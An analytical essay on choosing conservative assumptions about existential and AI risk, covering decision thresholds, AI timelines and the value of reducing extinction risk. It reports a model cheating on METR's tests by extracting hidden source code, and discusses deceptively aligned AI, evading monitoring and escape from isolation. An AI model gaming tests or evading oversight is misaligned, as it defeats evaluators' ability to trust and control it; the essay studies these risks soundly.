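# Choosing conservative assumptions about existential risk

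## What makes an assumption conservative

People who analyse very large risks often have to act before they know the key facts, so they make assumptions, which they tend to call "conservative", meaning cautious. The choice of assumption can matter greatly for an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), because analysts cannot observe human extinctions and correct the assumption afterwards. Two careful people can also choose opposite assumptions and each call theirs conservative without either being mistaken.

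*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a study of how to design AI that benefits people and does not harm them, gives the usual illustration, a toll bridge. The bridge's financiers need to forecast revenue, so they conservatively assume half the expected traffic. Its engineers need to know what load to design for, so they conservatively assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. If the best estimate is 10,000 vehicles a day, the financiers plan for 5,000 and the engineers for 100,000, even though both may accept that estimate.

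An assumption is conservative if an analyst chooses it so that, if it turns out wrong, the error is the less harmful one for the decision at hand. Financiers estimate revenue on the low side because they may default on a loan if they guess too high. Engineers estimate the load on a bridge on the high side, since wasting steel is less harmful than letting the bridge collapse with people on it. Whether a high or a low estimate is conservative therefore depends on the decision, and the word has no fixed meaning without one.

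Forecasting conservatism means predicting modest change, close to what is familiar. Engineering conservatism means designing for loads or dangers greater than expected. A missed danger is the error of treating something dangerous as safe, and a false alarm is the reverse. (Many authors write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree about which term refers to which error.) A default assumption is what an analyst takes to be true until evidence of a stated strength overturns it. Defaults need not be conservative, and many are just habits.

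### When nobody knows the probabilities

A bridge engineer can at least count cars, but analysts of existential risk mostly work under deep uncertainty, where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

The philosopher Elga gives an example of evidence this thin in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? If a biased coin had landed heads 83% of the time over thousands of tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss would be about 83%. For the bag, 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, so it is natural to think that one's confidence should cover a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%. Elga ultimately rejects this view, but anyone who holds a range and has to act on it needs a way to reach a decision,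 and making a conservative assumption is one way.

AI catastrophe looks like a case of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky compares it with two other dangers. For asteroid strikes, analysts can use actuarial statistics to estimate a small annual probability. For a proposed physics disaster, they can use a precise and well-confirmed theory to rule the event out or to set a tiny upper bound that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed. They have neither for AI, which Yudkowsky concludes makes it more worrying. That seems half right. Lacking both removes the grounds for dismissing the danger, but it doesn't make the danger larger, and it leaves low probabilities open as well as high ones. In a 2016 reader comment at Econlib, Yudkowsky also wrote that he does not know what year artificial general intelligence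 (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) will arrive, and that nobody else has good knowledge of it either.

### The bridge applied to AI

*Creating Friendly AI* has two tables of opposed assumptions. The first contrasts what is conservative for a futurist with what is conservative for a designer of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that acts for people's benefit. The second adds more pairs and labels one side of each nonconservative. The table below merges the main rows of both. In it, "takeoff" means an AI's climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

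| Question | Modest or comfortable assumption | Conservative assumption for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help | Rapidly and under its own direction |
| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| How much change must its friendliness survive? | Minor changes in intelligence and outlook | Drastic ones |
| What power does it have? | It works within the economy and needs human cooperation | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and needs nobody |
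| Can people unplug it? | Yes, if the first version goes wrong | No, so the first version must contain no irrecoverable error |
| Can people observe its thinking? | Yes, well enough to know it is friendly | No, and it could probably hide hostile thoughts |
| What if there are many AIs? | Serious harm would take a majority of them | One among millions can do severe damage |
| How good are the programmers? | They fully understand the problem | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

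The assumptions in the middle column may be fine as forecasts, but using them as a basis for design applies the financiers' bias to an engineering problem. In the row about unplugging, for example, designers who wrongly assume that somebody can always switch the first version off may never get to build a second. If they wrongly assume that nobody can, they will have spent effort on a safeguard they didn't need.

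Yudkowsky gives two reasons for leaning towards the right-hand column. One is that the harder case often includes the easier one. A bridge that will hold tanks will also hold a minivan. An AI that stays friendly while it controls strong nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) would probably stay friendly if it ran a city's traffic lights, and the reverse may not hold. This argument works only where the hard case contains the easy one, as it does for weight on a bridge. That is less obvious for speed of takeoff, because a plan for a takeoff of hours might not use the years of testing that a slow takeoff would allow. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky accepts that a strategy for sharp jumps in intelligence must therefore not leave people worse off if the jumps never come.

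His other reason is the size of the stakes. A traffic-control AI holds the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians. An AI with strong nanotechnology could affect billions of people and everyone who might come after them. On strict arithmetic, he argues, a 0.1% chance of the graver scenario should weigh as much as a certainty of the lesser one. The comparison is one of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With a world population of about 6 billion in 2001, and counting only people then alive:

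0.001 × 6 billion people = 6 million people = 1 × 6 million people

Counting future generations would push the break-even chance far below 0.1%. Yudkowsky says that he is not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and he concludes from the calculation only that people deciding which scenarios to prepare for should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. That is hard to dispute, but the calculation compares two scenarios, while people have to choose between courses of action. To do that, they also need to know what resources preparation would take and how much good it would do, which together determine how probable a scenario must be for caution to be worthwhile.

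The 0.1% also needs a basis. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise for *Creating Friendly AI* appears at the front of the work, later objected that showing that something scary is possible is very different from arguing that it is likely. His line opens *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a forum post requesting the Singularity Institute's actual probabilities and the steps by which it reached them. Yudkowsky agreed in a comment at Econlib that "possibility" means nothing and that only probabilities matter. He had also warned in 2001 that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. So the right-hand column does not justify assuming every horror that someone can describe.

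### Assuming something without believing it

The bridge engineer designs for 100,000 vehicles without expecting that many. Yudkowsky treats hardware the same way. He expected AI to run, at least at first, on conventional machines with several matched processors, but he still thought it fair to demand a method for keeping AI friendly that would work on mismatched chips prone to radiation errors. He reasoned that friendliness too fragile to survive a flipped bit is probably too fragile to survive an AI's redesign of its own mind, and he did not expect the extra robustness to take much more effort.

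Yudkowsky says he pictures an extremely fast takeoff because he thinks it is the most likely scenario, as well as the conservative assumption and the one with the highest stakes. He still held this view in 2008, when he wrote that sharp jumps in intelligence "constitute the dominant probability", though he granted that this was his opinion and that he could not calculate it precisely.

"Assume a fast takeoff" can express both a design requirement and a forecast, and evidence affects the two differently. If new findings lowered someone's probability of a fast takeoff from, say, 70% to 20%, they would no longer forecast one. The design requirement may well stand, though, because a safety plan that fails in a scenario with a one-in-five chance is a poor plan. It is also a mistake to conclude that careful people expect a fast takeoff because careful designers assume one, since designers can make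 that assumption as a precaution without thinking a fast takeoff is likely.

Philosophers call what the engineer does "acceptance". Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that people act on more than their beliefs. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and accepting it is neither believing it nor merely pretending. The engineer accepts the tenfold load while she sizes the girders, but if the finance office asks about next year's traffic, she should give her actual estimate of 10,000.

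Lennertz (2022) applies the same idea to probabilities, arguing that someone whose confidence covers a range can settle on a precise figure by accepting, in Bratman's sense, that the probability is that figure. Suppose toothpaste were the dangerous thing to find in Elga's bag. A person whose confidence that the bag contains toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80% could plan on 80% and still give the whole range when asked what she actually thought.

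### "Sounds normal" and "robust to uncertainty"

More than twenty years later, Bensinger (2023) used the toll bridge example in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* to explain why machine-learning researchers were doing so little about a risk that many of them claimed to take seriously. He thought they shared a default assumption that things will go well and that nothing has to change until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. A researcher working towards a machine that can do everything a human mind can do may sound conservative when predicting modest effects, but someone deciding whether to build that machine is conservative only if she refuses to risk the future on that prediction.

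Bensinger would rather not call the modest prediction conservative, because that confuses "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty". A plan is robust if it works across the range of things that might turn out to be true, including some that sound ridiculous.

As evidence, Bensinger cited a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In it, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The organisers had contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. A reader objected that worried researchers were probably more likely to respond, and Bensinger softened his wording. It is also unclear how much the answers reveal about what respondents believe, because someone asked for a figure can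 write "10%" without having a settled view.

Bensinger's claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's argument from stakes. He quotes the bridge passage but ends the quotation just before the sentence about 0.1%. Elsewhere in the post, he says the risk should not get major attention if it is very unlikely, because other technologies and risks compete for that attention. But he does not think it is unlikely. Like Yudkowsky on takeoff, he believes the alarming scenario and also recommends that people plan for it.

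One commenter objected to the bridge comparison, writing that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that your bridge will speed up the traffic a million times. Bensinger replied that he was hardly asking for conservatism. Hedging against a 1-in-1,000 risk would be conservative, he said, and designers of bridges and cars do that routinely. He wanted people who put such scenarios nearer 1 in 10 to take that estimate seriously. He cited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who in 2018 gave a hard (very fast) takeoff a probability of around 30%. Bensinger complained that people who adopted Christiano's general outlook neither planned for a 30% chance nor explained why they thought the chance was lower.

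The commenter replied that if your estimate is already 10%, treating it as 10% is not worst-case thinking, and asked what the quotation about bridges was for. This objection seems correct. Bensinger's complaint is about people who round 10% down to nothing, and ordinary expected value is enough to show that they are wrong. Yudkowsky's engineers start from their best estimate and then deliberately plan for ten times more. That extra step needs a separate justification, and a survey of researchers' best estimates cannot provide one.

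Another commenter on Bensinger's post proposed one meaning to cover both uses of the word: a conservative person takes the worst case duly into account. For a futurist who mainly wants to impress, the worst case is to say something that sounds stupid. For somebody who sets policy, it is millions of deaths. The commenter attached invented numbers, with a 10% chance of catastrophe throughout:

- A pundit whose words change nothing expects a score of −4.4 from raising the alarm and +0.8 from staying calm. The alarmist loses 5 points in the nine cases out of ten where nothing happens, and gains almost nothing from being right, because everyone is dead.
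- For somebody whose words do matter, suppose that raising the alarm lifts the chance of a serious response from 2% to 2.5%, and that such a response gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. The alarm then adds 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.0001 to the probability of survival. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 lives in expectation.

Both speakers hold the same belief, and both are being careful. The commenter admitted that this is a cynical picture of futurists and gave a kinder one, in which forecasters tone down their predictions because predictions about the future tend to be overdramatic. That correction is legitimate, but forecasters should make it when they estimate the risk. Someone who has already toned down her estimate to reach 10% should not tone it down again when she decides how to respond.

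Bensinger's reply does not answer one version of the complaint about million-fold traffic. Bridge engineers have long records of how traffic develops. Even without the records, they know what vehicles are, so they can calculate the load from heavy trucks filling every lane bumper to bumper. Another commenter pointed out that AI has no equivalent, because ten people asked what the builders are building, or what it will be able to do, would give ten different answers. The engineers' margin is feasible partly because a bridge has only so much room on it. AI designers who want a similar margin first have to argue about what the upper limit is, which is one of the things experts cannot agree on under deep uncertainty.

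## Stating the decision and finding the worse error

The toll bridge's financiers and engineers can see at once why their traffic figures differ, because each group knows what it will use its own figures for. People arguing about existential risk often don't say which decision their assumption is meant to inform, so when someone proposes to "be conservative and assume X", everyone else has to guess.

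Before calling an assumption conservative, it helps to write down the decision and the options that are really open to whoever takes it. The decision should be a specific choice, such as "Should this company let the model work overnight with nobody watching?", rather than a general question like "Should we worry about AI?" It also helps to write down the unknown fact that would settle the choice if somebody could look it up, the cost of treating a real danger as absent, and the cost of guarding against a danger that isn't there. The decision-maker can then see which error is worse, and she can call an assumption conservative if it leans away from that error.

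A decision-maker should measure each error by how much worse off it leaves her than the right choice would have. Suppose a disaster would destroy 1,000 units (of money, lives or anything else) and a safeguard that fully prevents it uses 1. If she buys the safeguard and there was never any danger, she has wasted 1 unit. If she goes without it and the danger is real, she loses 1,000 units, but the right choice would also have used 1, so her error accounts for 999.

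### How likely a danger has to be

These two costs fix how probable a danger must be before caution pays. Call the cost of a missed danger L, the cost of a false alarm K, and the probability that the danger is real p. Someone who treats the thing as safe loses L whenever it is dangerous, which averages out at pL. Someone who treats it as dangerous loses K whenever it is safe, which averages out at (1 − p)K. Caution has the lower expected cost when

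pL > (1 − p)K

Adding pK to both sides gives p(K + L) > K, and therefore

p > K / (K + L)

When L is 999 and K is 1, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If the loss from a false alarm, K, is 333 instead, the threshold is 333/1,332, or 25%. Suppose someone thinks the danger is 10% likely. Her expected loss from treating it as safe is 99.9. Her expected loss from treating it as dangerous is 0.9 if K is 1 and 299.7 if K is 333. She should take the precaution when K is 1 and decline it when K is 333, even though her belief is the same in both cases.

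Only the ratio of L to K matters, so she doesn't have to put a price on a life. She has to judge whether a missed danger is about three or about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, which is still a hard question but a smaller one.

Safeguards that only partly work raise the threshold. If the 1-unit safeguard prevents half of the 1,000-unit disaster, the loss from going without it in a dangerous world, L, is 500 − 1 = 499, and the threshold doubles to 1/500, or 0.2%. If it prevents a hundredth of the disaster, L is 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold is 10%. A terrible danger that nobody knows how to reduce can therefore justify less spending than a moderate danger with a cheap remedy, a point that Yudkowsky's comparison of stakes left out.

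The formula also needs a value for p, and under deep uncertainty people may have only a range. A range is enough if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. A range of 10% to 80%, like the one for Elga's bag, is entirely above a threshold of 0.1%, so people with that range can act without choosing a figure. If the threshold is 25%, the range includes it, and they need another rule for disputed probabilities. It helps to check whether the range includes the threshold before arguing about how pessimistic to be.

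If L is infinite, the threshold drops to zero, and any danger that somebody can describe calls for any precaution that somebody can name. Applying the formula to human extinction therefore requires a finite L.

### One model and three scores

AI developers and their customers often both want to know how much a model can do, but they may need to err in opposite directions when estimating it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered an unusually clear example of this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

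GPT-5.6 Sol cheated a lot. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of this than in any other public model it had run on the same software harness. The result then depended on what to do with the cheating attempts:

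| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far outside the range where it trusts its tasks.

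The cautious reading of these numbers depends on the decision. For a security team deciding how tightly to confine the model, underrating it is the worse error, so the high reading is the cautious one. A manager deciding whether to give the model a week of programming and use the result unchecked should lean towards 11.3 hours, because her worse error is overrating it. Even that figure may overstate what she can rely on the model to do, since a model still fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. METR doesn't draw these conclusions, but they follow from the two decisions.

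The manager and the security team also have a reason other than caution to score cheating differently. A manager who receives a program that passes the tests by reading the answers has received a broken program. A security team learns from the same cheating that the model can find and exploit holes in the system around it, which is part of what the team was worried about. But the team would be wrong to quote the 270-hour figure as evidence that the model can do that much honest work.

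The threshold helps to show when the choice of scoring affects the decision. Suppose a company wants stricter confinement for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Under METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure, 40 hours is the top of the model's 95% interval. Read loosely, and ignoring doubts about the tasks themselves, that leaves about a 2.5% chance that the true figure is higher. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%, and the company should confine the model under any of the scorings. If a missed danger is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The company would then confine the model under either of the other scorings but not under the standard one, so it would have to decide how to treat the cheating.

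METR itself did not simply pick the most alarming number. It looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and at the long-term trend, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. That seems the right order of work: use other evidence to narrow the range first, and lean towards the safer end of whatever range is left. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result of their review.)

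A low count of bad behaviour can mean that a model behaves well or that it avoids detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. The manager would welcome a clean record, but for the security team it is evidence of good conduct only if they have reason to think their monitoring still works.

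### Planning for AI that comes early or late

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world, called "timelines" in the field, raise the same problem over decades. Assuming that AI will come soon is cautious for projects that have to be finished before it comes. For a project that needs many years to produce results, the same assumption is a reason to abandon it, and if AI comes late the loss can be serious.

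*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought labels rough, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table below draws on its examples and adds the book and the new research field from the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026).

| Project | Planning assumption that favours it | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
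|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with today's techniques | Short | The techniques go out of date before anyone needs the plans |
| Investing in the companies now in front | Short | A slump or a new competitor wipes out the gains |
| Outreach to school and college students | Long | AI arrives before the students start work |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | Long | They are still in junior office when it matters |
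| Building an AI safety community in China | Long | There is no time to build it |
| Writing a book or founding a research field | Long | The work appears too late |

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real impact, and that there is roughly a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have had if time were no concern. If the alternative is a quick project that is worth the same whenever AI comes, the book is the better choice if finishing it in time would be worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much as the project. Ord adds that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to have an impact remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

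A reader who commented on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* still thought that most people should concentrate on short timelines. The reader put about 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that work aimed at early AI achieves more for the same effort if AI does come early. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the quick project is worth three times as much if AI arrives within five years. On Ord's 1 in 5, its average value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the book has to be worth 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 times the quick project's ordinary value. On the reader's 50%, the quick project averages 2 and the book has to be worth four times as much. (Ord and the reader have slightly different milestones in mind.) Many books would meet the 1.75 threshold but far fewer would meet the threshold of 4, which accounts for most of the disagreement.

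The reader also expected work on short timelines to remain more useful if AI came late than work on long timelines would if AI came early. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who tackle urgent problems now can move on to others later. But it doubts that short timelines offer more leverage in every case. It estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if research automation comes around 2035 than if it comes in 2027, assuming in both cases that AI doesn't seize control. Cutting the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would then do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers could plausibly achieve the larger cut by working on the problem immediately. Funders probably can't, because it takes years to find good uses for very large sums.

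So a researcher and a funder who agree about everything can reasonably plan for different dates. A funder can also support some projects that assume AI comes early and others that assume it comes late. Ord recommends this kind of hedging. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while specialists in AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. He also warns against treating uncertainty as permission to choose whichever credible outcome one prefers. If the volcano next to a town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't carry on as if it won't just because experts find that credible too. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, Ord said governments should prepare for early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

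People who must pick one deadline can adapt the threshold. Suppose a team is preparing a defence and can finish sooner by spending more. Let L be the loss from each year without the defence after AI arrives, and K the loss from each year of needless haste. Putting off the deadline a little saves money if AI hasn't arrived by then and does harm if it has. The team should stop putting it off when the chance that AI has already arrived reaches K/(K + L). Ord's forecast has a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, 20% within 5 and 50% by 2038. The team should therefore aim to be ready in 3 years if a late year is nine times as bad as a hasty one, and in 5 years if it is four times as bad. It should plan for Ord's median of 2038 only if both errors are equally bad. This assumes that losses build up evenly year by year, which may be wrong because a single unprotected year could be fatal.

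Before reading a deadline off anybody's forecast, the team has to check what the forecast is about. Current ones differ enormously in date and almost as much in definition:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They published in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.
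- The same group had earlier forecast an "Automated Coder". In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports.
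- Ord's 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.
- An expert panel called LEAP gave a median of 2050 for AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a human.

The LEAP figure comes from Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). Lee compares it with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and asks how anyone could judge that prediction right or wrong. Someone could consistently expect automated researchers in 2027 and expect AI to meet LEAP's standard much later, but definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole 23-year gap. The forecasters also disagree about AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd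 (2026) scored the predictions and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the past 18 months than occurred.

A reader of Ord's essay complained that Ord's milestone was vague and that people would argue for years about whether AI had reached it. Ord accepted that it was vague, but replied that he wanted to know when work on AI has to be finished. If he forecast a precise milestone instead, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. He seems right about planning, though a vague milestone makes it harder to notice that a forecast has failed. Someone training safety researchers probably cares most about when AI can do their research, while a labour ministry has more use for LEAP's definition.

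### When pessimism weakens the case for prevention

So far the analyst has supplied L herself. For human extinction, L depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, which makes it hard to say which assumption is cautious. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that, on many assumptions, the more danger humanity is in, the less it is worth spending to reduce that danger, although the opposite seems natural.

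He begins with a simple model from Ord's work, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If people survive the present century, they gain v for it, then (1 − r)v on average for the next century, (1 − r)²v for the one after, and so on. The sum is v/r. Surviving this century is therefore worth 5v if the risk is 20% per century, and 1,000v if it is 0.1%.

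Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of survival rises by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century, the same as halving a risk of 2%. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity now, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 2%.

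The result changes if the risk later falls. Let it drop to s in every century after this one. Survival is then worth v/s, and the gain is

fr × v/s = frv/s

With f = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the gain is 0.1v if s is also 0.2, and 200v if s is 0.0001. The danger this century and the action against it are the same in both cases, so the 2,000-fold difference comes entirely from the later risk, s.

The assumed level of later risk therefore also changes how likely a disaster must be to justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution gives up a hundredth of a century's value and fully prevents a disaster that would otherwise end humanity. If later risk stays at 20% per century, the precaution is justified only if the disaster is more than 0.2% likely. If later risk falls to 0.01% per century, that threshold drops to one in a million.

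"Assume the worst" is therefore ambiguous. Assuming that the risk is high now strengthens the case for prevention, but assuming that it will stay high in later centuries weakens it. If the worse error is to neglect a preventable extinction, the conservative assumption is that later risk will be low. Somebody more worried about diverting money from people in poverty would lean towards assuming that it will stay high.

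Thorstad calls the hopeful view, that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives, the "time of perils" hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. He accepts that it could make prevention enormously valuable, provided the dangerous period is short. Under his formula, with the same 20% risk per century during the period and 0.01% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160v if the period lasts two centuries, 26.9v if it lasts ten and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. (His prose gives the 160 figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but his own table and formula give 16 for that.) He argues that someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time.

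Defenders of the hypothesis have several replies. Carl Shulman, quoted by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks the risk quite likely approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because AI with the right goals would block other threats. He adds that if this is more than 50% likely, civilisation's life expectancy is already very long. The formula supports his point. If there is a 50% chance that s is 0.0001, and s is otherwise 0.2, the average gain is about 100v. Even a 1% chance gives 2.1v, 21 times the gain in the constant-risk model.

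A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, disputed the assumption of constant risk more directly. The reader expected people to spend more on staying alive as they grow richer, until a further cut in risk costs as much as it is worth. The risk would then depend on how much future there was to protect. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that change over time, so that people can test how much the answer depends on each assumption.

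Thorstad doubts that anything he examines would reduce risk enough, since going from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold drop. The greater unity that some writers hope for would give each government more people to protect, but far fewer than 2,000 times as many in the largest countries. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so if either government came to care about everyone, it would have fewer than seven times as many to protect. The United States, with about 4%, would have about 25 times as many. Thorstad also points out that pessimists blame today's risk on powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. However, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which people like Shulman see as the main way out.

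Rethink Priorities examined that route and listed 18 premises that the case for overwhelming value may need, from the feasibility of advanced AI to the claim that the future will be good. It concluded that a low credence in the whole is reasonable. Anyone relying on this case alone would have to be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. Rethink Priorities gives no probabilities for the individual premises and calls the list a brainstorming exercise, so the length of the list shouldn't carry much weight. Eighteen independent premises at 90% each would give a combined probability of 15%, and at 75% each about 0.6%. The premises probably aren't independent, since AI capable enough to be a grave threat is also more likely to be able to remove other threats.

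Prevention is still valuable even if risk stays high. A 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth a tenth of a century of everyone's lives, and a government could justify a large budget on that basis without any view about the far future. But it would no longer follow that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs every other good cause.

All of these sums also take v to be positive. Kruus (2025) questions this in *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He argues that forecasts in most fields become unreliable within decades, while the usual estimates of humanity's future assume good lives for 100 million years or more. If people have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad, he argues, reducing extinction risk does less good per dollar than certain global health charities. If v were negative, a low later risk would multiply the harm by the same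 factor of 2,000.

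## Testing the reason for assuming the worst

The bridge engineers who plan for ten times the expected traffic deliberately exceed their best estimate. People who work on AI alignment (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend) often go further and assume that something will go as badly as it can. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, lists six reasons for doing so. He thinks researchers often confuse them, and says he confused two of them himself until just before he wrote the list.

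Mary Phuong, who commented on his draft, suggested separating two questions: when people should believe things will go badly, and when they should work on the cases where things go badly, however likely those are. Someone who says "assume the AI is lying" may be answering either question, just as "assume a fast takeoff" can be a forecast or a design requirement.

When somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched, the answer also depends on which of the six reasons applies. The answers below paraphrase Shlegeris, except for the last, where he gives none.

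| Reason | What it supports | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for the flaw | Believing that the opponent will use any flaw it can find | It would be an odd thing to do, but something powerful is looking for exactly such odd things |
| Most possibilities are bad | Believing in a bad outcome about as firmly as bad outcomes are common | It isn't far-fetched, and we should argue about how common they are |
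| A solution to the hard case covers easier ones | Working on the hard case | Perhaps, but a solution would work however things turn out |
| Effort counts most in certain worlds | Working on those worlds | Perhaps, but that is where work makes the most difference |
| Many unlikely failures add up | Believing that one of them may well happen, and removing them | This one probably won't happen, but it is still worth removing |
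| Plans run late | Correcting one's own forecasts | Look at how similar plans turned out |

### Searching for a flaw or stumbling on one

Suppose an AI can choose among a million actions, ten of them disastrous. If it chose at random, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100,000. If it wants a disaster and can recognise one, the chance is close to 1, however many harmless actions there are. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposals of an AI with harmful goals, and he expects the AI to come up with something they miss. Blocking nine of the ten disastrous actions would cut the risk from a random choice tenfold, but it would barely reduce the risk from an AI that can find the tenth.

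To defeat this argument, a critic has to show that nothing is searching for the flaw, that there is no flaw, or that the opponent couldn't find it. The worst case to plan for is therefore the worst one the opponent can find, which may be much less severe than the worst one anyone can describe. Shlegeris gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the possibility that an AI discovers new physics during training and uses it to escape from a computer with no network connection. He thinks a hostile AI would probably wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they will want to do to make money. The opponent need not be hostile. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw in one of METR's tests when it extracted hidden source code to pass, and people who design tests have to plan for that whatever the model's motives.

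Training works differently. Developers train most AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on training tasks. Shlegeris cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that there are more paths to an AI that only pretends to be aligned than to one that robustly is. But gradient descent isn't designed to find dangerous models. If half the models it might find are safe, people have about a 50% chance of getting a safe one, and cutting the dangerous share from 50% to 5% cuts the risk tenfold. The risk depends on how common dangerous models are, because one that training never produces can't hurt anybody.

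More paths to a result don't necessarily make it more likely, because training could follow some paths far more often than others. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, criticises the same inference in energy research. In one study, researchers collected 162 global energy scenarios and inferred from them that some renewable sources were more likely to play an important role. That would follow only if the scenarios were equally probable and either covered all the possibilities or sampled them fairly, and Betz sees no grounds for assuming this. People who say that most possible AIs are dangerous likewise need an argument about which ones training tends to produce.

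### Solving the harder problem

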